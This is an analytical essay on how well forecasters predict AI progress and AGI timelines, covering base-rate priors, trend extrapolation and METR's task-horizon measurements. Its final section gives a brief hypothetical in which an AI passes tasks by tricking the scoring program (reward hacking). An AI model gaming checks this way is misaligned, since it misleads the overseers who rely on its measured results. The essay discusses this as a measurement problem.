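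Sources give different results for LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems from the third quarter of that year. The two figures may come from different problem sets, since the problems change over time, and the institute warns that scores on later sets could be lower. According to a comment on the institute's article, one set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. With so few problems, three more correct answers would raise the score from 33% to 53%. Both figures are well above the 14% that the median expert had predicted for 2026.

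Todd graded his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss, though he reports his failures openly. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and in both of his misses he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a test score that had risen from 2% to 4% to go later from 10% to 12%, when a doubling to 20% would have been closer to the pattern.

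The five forecasts on Todd's list that were too low are closer to one large mistake than to five independent ones. Scores in mathematics and programming rose together, for much the same reasons, and companies earned more partly because their models had improved. But most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he says this cautious forecast was right.

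Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, made forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly exact on a test of machine learning research, too low by about 13 points on a test of using a computer and by 20 on a test of hacking, and too high by about 7 on a test of fixing software. Their worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

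Half of these forecasters expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, a much earlier date than most AI researchers gave. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted no better than those who expected them later. If anything, they did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance. This comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that people who expect AGI soon are better at predicting what happens next, as the group's early dates might suggest.

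### From one year to twenty

People probably use results like Todd's most often to argue that if forecasters keep underestimating next year's progress, AGI will also come sooner than they expect. This argument requires an assumption that people rarely state.

A forecast of AGI depends on how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. A forecaster in 2025 might think AGI is 100 points away on some scale and expect AI to gain 5 points a year, which puts AGI in 2045. A year later, AI has gained 10 points on her tests. If she counts the whole gain as progress toward AGI and expects the same gain every year, 90 points remain at 10 a year, and her forecast moves to 2035. But if she decides that half the gain was only skill at taking tests, 95 points remain at 5 a year, and her forecast is still 2045.

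She was wrong by a factor of two about the year in both cases. Whether she was also wrong by ten years about AGI depends on how much the tests measure what AGI requires, and a one-year forecast can't settle that. Real forecasters disagree about this too. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. They disagree more about what test scores mean than about how quickly the scores will rise.

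Dates on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, also show that the expected arrival of AGI can move later even when AI does better on tests than forecast. Metaculus has a "weak" AGI question, with fairly modest requirements, and a "strong" one that includes robotics. In October 2022, its users expected weak AGI in 2028 and strong AGI in 2040, according to Hadshar. By 2025 the wait for strong AGI had fallen to about five years, according to Sarma and colleagues, which implies roughly 2030. But in July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for strong AGI. The strong date had moved about two years later during a year in which AI beat most forecasts of its test scores.

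Part of that may be the passing of time, which pushes back the date of anyone who gives AGI the same chance every year. The rest may reflect doubts about robots, a change in who was forecasting, or a belief that test scores had become a worse guide. The Metaculus data don't show which. The weak date, by contrast, barely moved in almost four years, so Metaculus users went from expecting the event in about six years to expecting it in about two, as one would expect if they had been roughly right.

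The Forecasting Research Institute compared Persuasion Tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so someone who thought AI would probably be harmless was about as likely to have a good record as someone who feared human extinction. This is weak evidence against using short-term records to decide whom to believe about distant risks. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and so few questions give an imprecise measure of a person's skill, which would hide a real connection if there was one.

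Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, explains why a good short-term record might mislead. People become good forecasters by predicting, checking and adjusting, but twenty-year questions give them hardly any chances to do this. They may also pick up habits that work only at short range, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think, which is good advice for predicting next month's news but may be bad advice for the next two decades.

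His example, like the 1997 forecasts about the use of nuclear weapons, concerns a rare catastrophe. It has a 2% chance of happening each year. Dora always forecasts 2%, which is correct, and Emil always forecasts 0%. Each year without a catastrophe adds 0.0004 to Dora's total penalty under the Brier rule and nothing to Emil's. The chance of twenty such years in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so after twenty years Emil will probably have the better score. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, Dora's total is 0.98 and Emil's is 1.00, so even then their scores barely differ, although Dora understood the danger and Emil ignored it.

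Good short-term forecasters also disagree with one another about AGI. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In January 2023 the group put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. A few months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given 1% and about 21% for the same dates, but they were forecasting whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed. Some of the difference comes from these definitions, but probably not all of it, so anyone who wants to rely on the best forecasters still has to choose which ones.

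Some of Sempere's other objections concern the questions themselves. Forecasters who are paid for correct answers have a reason to predict that AI won't bring unimaginable wealth, because the prize would be worth little to them if it did. A forecast of disaster will look wrong if it persuades people to prevent the disaster. And answers to questions about human extinction come too late to be useful to anyone.

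He calls it a "Faustian bargain" to ask both short-term and long-term questions, wait for the short-term answers, and give more weight to the long-term views of whoever did best. But he doesn't reject the bargain outright, since people who rely on alternatives such as trusting famous thinkers, building theoretical models or writing scenarios often have no scored record. He thinks it would be a mistake to abandon forecasting for a method that has the same weaknesses but makes them harder to see. This is a fair defence of forecasting as the least bad choice, but it isn't a reason to trust a particular date.

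A stronger reply is that bias can carry over even if skill doesn't. A sensible forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her own next revision. If she expects to bring her date forward by five years next year, she should do so today. AI researchers brought theirs forward in every round of the AI Impacts survey, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and 2042. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's experts and superforecasters also expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. People who adjust too slowly to the evidence would revise repeatedly in one direction, and those who are slow to adjust their forecasts of test scores may well be slow with AGI too.

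I think this is the best argument that the researchers' dates are still too late, but it has limits. The success of language models probably caused most of the revisions, so they are closer to one surprise than to several. Metaculus users moved their strong date ten years earlier and then partly back, which doesn't look like a steady bias. The argument also doesn't show how far the dates should move, so it would support making 2042 somewhat earlier, but not replacing it with 2027.

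Better evidence will come in 2030, when the next batch of tournament questions comes due. The institute can then see whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight. One of the questions is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Only five AI experts answered it, giving a 9% chance, while superforecasters gave 1%.

### When the forecaster is an AI

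AI systems now compete with people at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores them on two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and more often concern one-off events that call for judgement.

In October 2025 the best language model the Forecasting Research Institute had tested had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. On the institute's panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member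 of the public in 2033.

By July 2026 AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Cassi's system also ranked above them on the market questions, the first time any AI had done so. Beating the superforecasters is harder than matching them, so the panel hasn't strictly been proved wrong, but the straight-line forecast was closer than any of the three groups' forecasts.

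"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal skill. The institute is comparing today's systems with forecasts that people made in 2024, on different questions, using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every year. It plans to collect new human forecasts. Other comparisons in 2026 were less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of bots on Metaculus questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the very best people still had a small lead that would last about six months.

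Several superforecasters on the panel had said beforehand that an early win for AI would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects their reasons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest here, but the reasons are sensible. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data is a great advantage. The institute also tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one could beat the human score by luck.

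The more serious limit for AGI forecasts is how long the questions take to resolve. A system enters the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its rank is some evidence of its skill over weeks. An AI could easily produce ten thousand forecasts today of the probability of AGI by 2046, but people would have to wait until 2046 to find out how good they were. Testing it on past events would be quicker, but a model trained on recent text may have memorized the outcomes. A model trained only on text from before 2006 could not have done so, but it would have far less to learn from, and its record would be little evidence of how well the systems people want to consult can forecast.

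## Base rates for an event that has never happened

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for what is special about the case. AGI has never been built, so its base rate is literally 0%, but the same was true of powered airplane flight in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers achieved it.

A forecaster can better estimate the chance of AGI by counting the years in which people have tried to build it and failed, since each year of failure lowers the chance of success she should expect in the next. She can also look at how long people took to achieve other ambitious goals. The two methods work best together, because the count of failures is of little use without some idea of how hard the task looked at the start, which the comparison with other goals can provide.

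### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day and that, before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in N days, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Three sunrises in three days give 80%, whereas dividing sunrises by days would give 100%.

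Every year of AI research so far has ended without AGI. Suppose that researchers have a fixed but unknown chance p of building it in any given year. A forecaster's prior is the weight she gives each possible value of p before she sees any results. A convenient prior is Beta(1, b), which weights each value of p in proportion to (1 − p)^(b − 1). With b = 1, every value is equally likely, as Laplace assumed. A larger b puts more weight on small values of p.

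The chance of a year without AGI is 1 − p, so each such year multiplies the weights by 1 − p, and n of them turn Beta(1, b) into Beta(1, b + n). The average value of p is then 1/(b + n + 1), which is the chance of success next year. The chance of failure is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). The chance of failing m years in a row is

(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m)

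Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving (b + n)/(b + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of AGI within m years = m/(b + n + m)

When n = 0, the probability is m/(b + m), which equals 50% when m = b. So b is the number of years within which, before anyone began trying, the forecaster would have given the event an even chance of happening.

AI research is usually dated from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so 64 years had passed without AGI by 2020. The table gives the chance of AGI in the following 16 years, up to 2036.

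| b | Even odds, as seen from 1956 | Chance of 64 years without AGI | Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1957 | 1.5% | 16/81 = 20% |
| 99 | 2055 | 61% | 16/179 = 9% |
| 299 | 2255 | 82% | 16/379 = 4% |
| 999 | 2955 | 94% | 16/1,079 = 1.5% |

The third column shows how well each prior predicted what happened. Laplace's prior did terribly, since it gave a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. But the 64 years without AGI hardly help anyone choose among the other priors. The prior with b = 999 predicted them only about one and a half times as well as the one with b = 99, yet it gives a forecast of 1.5% rather than 9%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on what the forecaster believed before looking at the record.

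The formula also leaves out nearly everything people know about AI. It counts the years since 2020 only as six more failures, despite ChatGPT and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. In 2026, with n = 70 and m = 10, the four chances of AGI by 2036 therefore fall to 12%, 6%, 3% and 1%.

### Choosing the prior

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to choose b from evidence. Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy and defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly update on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used and whether AGI had arrived. His question was what this person should believe. (He also built a separate model of how fast AI might improve itself.)

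He described each prior by the chance of success in the first year, which is 1/(b + 1), so b = 299 means 1 in 300. He used four reference classes to help choose the first-year chance.

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Over 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic 1 in 50 | Most informative |
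| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About 10 attempts, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to succeed within ten years | Under 1 in 100, perhaps under 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases, by assumption | Under 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 open ones each year | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

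Davidson deliberately mixed reference classes that suggest high probabilities with others that suggest low ones, according to Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his work. Each class has an obvious weakness. The 11 technologies are all successes, a bias he tried to correct for in his cautious estimate. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

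Other technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on the whole method. One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing the work, observed that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead. If the prior gave all such projects a good chance of early success, it would predict far more technological revolutions than people have ever seen.

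Davidson settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. That range gives a 1.5–9% chance of AGI by 2036, and his best guess gives 4%. He called all the arguments behind his estimate fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

The starting date makes fairly little difference if early years are given less weight. If the count begins in 2000 instead of 1956, the 4.2% becomes 4.8%. The count could even start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting each ancient year as much as a modern one cuts the chance to 0.2%, but technology hardly changed in most of those years. Davidson tried weighting each year by population, economic growth or technical progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then counted for only about 140 to 220 modern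 years, and the chance came out at about 3%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people than a year in 2020. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as one attempt. He took AI research to be growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. At those rates, one year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure become 159 typical years, and the 16 years to come become 40:

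40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

The chance doubles because the numbers of past failures and future attempts both grow while b stays the same. With Laplace's b = 1, the answer would stay at about 20%.

Davidson also counted attempts by computing power, treating each 1% increase in the most anyone had used to develop a single AI system as one attempt. To do this, he had to estimate how much computing was equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computing. He estimated that total research effort doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to roughly five doublings of computing.

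The central estimate from computing power was 15%, mainly because computing was growing so fast and partly because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting from a recent date. The estimate also depended on how much companies would spend. His conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but in 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

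For his headline estimate, Davidson intuitively gave 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted these weights for the failures so far, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1–18% by 2036 and 5–35% by 2100.

These chances are far lower than those from surveys. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Much of the gap is presumably because Davidson deliberately left out evidence such as what AI can already do. In 2021 he thought this evidence should *lower* the chance of AGI in the next few years, because AI was far from being able to run a company or conduct scientific research. That adjustment is harder to defend now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics.

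Davidson found that assuming AGI needs several separate breakthroughs raised its estimated chance by 2036, when he kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%. Requiring two breakthroughs raised the estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The extra requirements make success in the early decades less likely, which leaves more of the fixed 25% for later ones. The person in isolation doesn't know how many breakthroughs have already happened. If she knew that several were still missing, her estimate could fall.

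### What the reviewers said

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the basic assumption that every year is an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. One commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach useless because there is no clear "first trial". Davidson answers that the approach doesn't need trials, because the formula m/(b + m) also works as a plain statement of how long AGI might take, whatever the process behind it. He argues that other reasonable curves would change his result by less than a factor of two, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

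Three academic reviews raised deeper problems. The computer scientist Joe Halpern thought the report was the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He objected that a single probability doesn't show whether the odds are known or guessed, which is Knight's distinction again. He also doubted that Davidson had thought of everything that could matter. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI.

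The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that the 7.3% in a draft was far too precise for such a vague question and such subjective inputs. They wanted a wider range or an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes models that don't require a state of belief to be a single exact number. Picard and Vander Wiel similarly argue in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions* that if nobody knows the right prior exactly, using just one makes the results look more precise than they are. This is a serious problem here because the prior largely determines the answer.

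In Davidson's simplest model, the chance of AGI is highest in the first year and falls from then on. The economist Robin Hanson worried that if the true probability is concentrated around some later date, the model is most wrong about the early years, which Davidson wanted to estimate. Hanson would trust such a model more for a median date. But with b = 299 and calendar years as trials, the median as seen from 2020 is the year 2383, which is too distant to be much help in planning.

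### The case against using such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, whichever prior is used. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to those who disagree, and that a probability alone is not enough. A forecaster must support it with past cases, a theory or her own record, and they think none of the three is adequate for extinction risk.

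Past cases are useful only if the forecaster can say which ones are comparable. This is the reference class problem. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder in politics. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The choice is harder still for extinction caused by AI, which people have compared with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

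A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can use physics and data on thousands of small impacts to estimate the risk. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

Without a base rate, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In the Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. We can't use track records to tell who is right about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first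 forecaster comes out ahead.

Their conclusion is about public policy, and it depends on how poor the evidence is. They don't claim that giving probabilities for unique events is wrong in principle, and they don't mind if companies use such probabilities.

### From extinction to arrival dates

The reference class problem is less severe for AGI's arrival than for extinction. People have often set out to build an ambitious technology and succeeded, so Davidson's list of 11 is better evidence about AGI than extinct animals are about human extinction. But his most relevant class allowed first-year chances from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, which put the probability of AGI by 2036 between 0.5% and 12%. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, whereas the insurer's estimates differ by a fifth.

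The lack of an accepted theory is as much a problem for forecasting when AGI will arrive as for forecasting extinction. Some forecasters estimate how much computing AGI needs from the amount the human brain uses, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than those behind asteroid forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records is much weaker for forecasts of AGI. It concerns forecasters who confuse a one-in-a-million risk with a 1% risk, and hardly anybody thinks that AGI within twenty years is a one-in-a-million event. Forecasters can also build a record on earlier milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting some AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others, but they think milestones clear enough to score tend not to matter much. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine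 intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

The justification a forecast needs also depends on how a government uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor require less justification for preparing for economic disruption than for restricting AI development. By that standard, a rough estimate of when AGI will arrive could justify a retraining scheme but not a ban on new models.

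### Declining to give a number

Defenders of such estimates reply that a decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a city can spend $1 million on a precaution that will save it $20 million if AGI arrives by 2036 and nothing otherwise. On average, the precaution pays for itself if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. A council that rejects it because nobody can know the chance makes the same decision as one that thinks the chance is below 5%, but gives no figure for others to challenge.

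The council could answer that it had no such figure in mind, and that writing down a guess doesn't make it more than a guess. But *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends stating probabilities partly because they show over time who predicts AI progress accurately.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, and they prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also say restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers objected that people who distrust forecasts this much can't be confident about the effects of restrictions either.

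Even a weak base rate makes extreme confidence hard to defend. Suppose someone in 2020 had put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.1%. In the calendar-year formula this requires b = 15,920, so in 1956 she would have given AGI even odds of arriving by about the year 17,900. Sixty-four years of failure would not have justified so low an estimate without some special reason to think AGI nearly impossible. Every value of b above zero gives a chance below 20%, so anyone who gave a chance of 20% or more had to rely on other evidence.

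Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence has to be. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. New evidence multiplies those odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Davidson's 8% corresponds to odds of 8 to 92, so reaching 50% requires evidence about 11.5 times likelier if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. Someone impressed by AI's progress since 2020 could reasonably think that progress is strong enough evidence.

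Reaching 99% is much harder. Even from 18%, the top of Davidson's range, the evidence would have to favour AGI by a factor of about 450. The four AI results in the Persuasion Tournament favoured the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of between 3 and 65. Near-certainty that AGI won't arrive is easier to reach, since someone who starts from 1%, the bottom of the range, needs a factor of only about 10 to get down to 0.1%. The base rate is therefore a stronger argument against people who are sure that AGI will come by 2036 than against those who are sure it won't.

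## Trend lines and near-term indicators

Davidson's base rates leave out, by design, what AI can already do and how fast it is improving. Forecasters who extend trend lines start with this information. They measure how quickly something has improved and assume it will keep improving at the same rate, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings. The success of that one forecast proves little about the method, but researchers have tried it on thousands of other cases.

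### Fifty-three falling costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, from transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing to polyester and milk. For each technology, they picked a past date, projected costs forward using the average yearly change over the previous five years, and compared the forecast with what happened. Repeating this from every possible starting date gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years.

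Costs jump around from year to year, and these shocks accumulate. A forecaster also has only m years of data from which to estimate the average change, and any mistake in that average counts again in every year she looks ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of one year's shock, measured in the natural logarithm of the cost. The τ comes from the shocks and the τ²/m from the misjudged average. The typical error is the square root of the whole expression. The table works it out for m = 7 and compares it with a chaotic system in which an error of the same initial size doubles every year.

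| Years ahead | τ + τ²/7 | Typical error | Error if it doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.1K | 1.1K |
| 5 | 8.57 | 2.9K | 17K |
| 10 | 24.3 | 4.9K | 547K |

For solar panels, K is about 0.15 and the cost fell by about 10% a year. Extending that trend for ten years gives a cost of 37% of today's. An error of 4.9K is a factor of about 2.1 either way, so the cost would typically end up between 18% and 77% of today's, which is a wide range but entirely below today's cost. If the error doubled every year, it would be a factor of 13 after five years, and the forecast would be useless.

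Real errors were larger than this simple formula implies. The forecaster has to estimate K too, and shocks tend to persist, so one good year is often followed by another. With both corrections, the typical ten-year error rises from 4.9K to about 8K. The errors still grew as Farmer and Lafond expected, which at long range is roughly in proportion to time.

They also found that technologies that improve faster do so less steadily. K was roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so errors can be converted into years of progress. A ten-year forecast would typically be off by about four years' worth of progress under the simple formula and about six with the corrections. That will disappoint someone who needs to know the year, but it is much better than having no forecast.

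This counts against the claim that small events make every long-term technology forecast worthless. The 53 records cover strikes, wars, lucky discoveries and sudden changes of trend, yet the average rate of improvement still helped predict progress ten or more years ahead. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on how much of a product people had made so far were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone.

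The sample favours the method, though. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs weren't clearly falling, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave nuclear power out. Experts also forecast it badly, underestimating American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for decades. At horizons beyond eleven years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast from the trend, and fewer technologies had records long enough to test.

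Some trends last partly because people rely on them. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and chip companies then planned around that pace because any company that fell behind would lose customers. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI companies that expect rapid progress may likewise spend enough to bring it about.

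### Task horizons

There is no equivalent of cost per watt for progress towards AGI. The best-known substitute is METR's task horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the length of the task. A standard form of such a curve is

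chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer.

If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task. For a 95% chance, the task can take no more than about 51 minutes, and for 99% it must take less than ten. These are roughly the numbers for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

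A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI works unattended. The AI usually finishes several times faster. METR's human testers were more like new freelancers who had never seen the project, so the horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do two days of an experienced employee's work. A horizon is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

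Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the rate depends on which models the forecaster includes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates using more tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the usual rounded figure of four months.

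A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to go from 16 hours to 2,000 hours | Date reached, starting in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 4.0 years | Spring 2030 |
| 185 days | 3.5 years | Late 2029 |
| 135 days | 2.6 years | End of 2028 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 89 days | 1.7 years | Early 2028 |

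Farmer and Lafond's results support using the slower rates. For the technologies they studied, a longer record gave better forecasts, as one would expect if each technology's underlying rate stayed about the same. If the same is true of AI, its fast progress over the last two years was mostly luck, and forecasters should use all the data. But AI's underlying rate may have changed. Progress stayed on the faster trend, which is partly why Todd's forecasts were too low. So far the recent data have given better forecasts, but the evidence for this covers only about two years.

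AI task horizons have also grown faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's sample. Even at 210 days per doubling, the rate is almost one and a half times that of DNA sequencing, their fastest-improving technology. If technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily, as their data suggest, a trend in task horizons should have unusually wide error bars.

### Which errors matter

METR's time horizons are based on estimates of how long tasks take people, which are uncertain because some tasks had few successful human attempts and others had none. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would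 shift by a factor of 2.3.

A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, it moves the date at which AI reaches 2,000 hours by about five months, whereas choosing a doubling time of 210 days instead of 89 moves it by more than two years. Mistakes about the present level therefore matter much less than mistakes about the rate. The estimated rate could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

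A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the earlier growth in horizons easier, but it can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already over 30 minutes, where difficulty rises about as METR assumes.

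We can't tell from this whether the trend will continue to 2,000 hours. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown. But the start of an S-curve looks exponential, and METR points out that tiny differences in early data can imply very different ceilings.

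### An indicator near its limit

According to METR (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are hard to add because timing three people on a single 2,000-hour task would take a year and 6,000 hours of skilled work, and the models being tested would be obsolete by the end.

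With few long tasks, a handful of results can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an AI passes six of ten 16-hour tasks, but in two of them it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR looks for these cases, which it calls reward hacks, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. If they accept all six passes, the success rate is 60%, and the curve above (with β = 1) gives a horizon of 24 hours. If they reject the two, the rate is 40% and the horizon is under 11 hours. The first horizon is more than double the second, so the reviewers' decision about two runs would change the estimate by more than four months of progress would.

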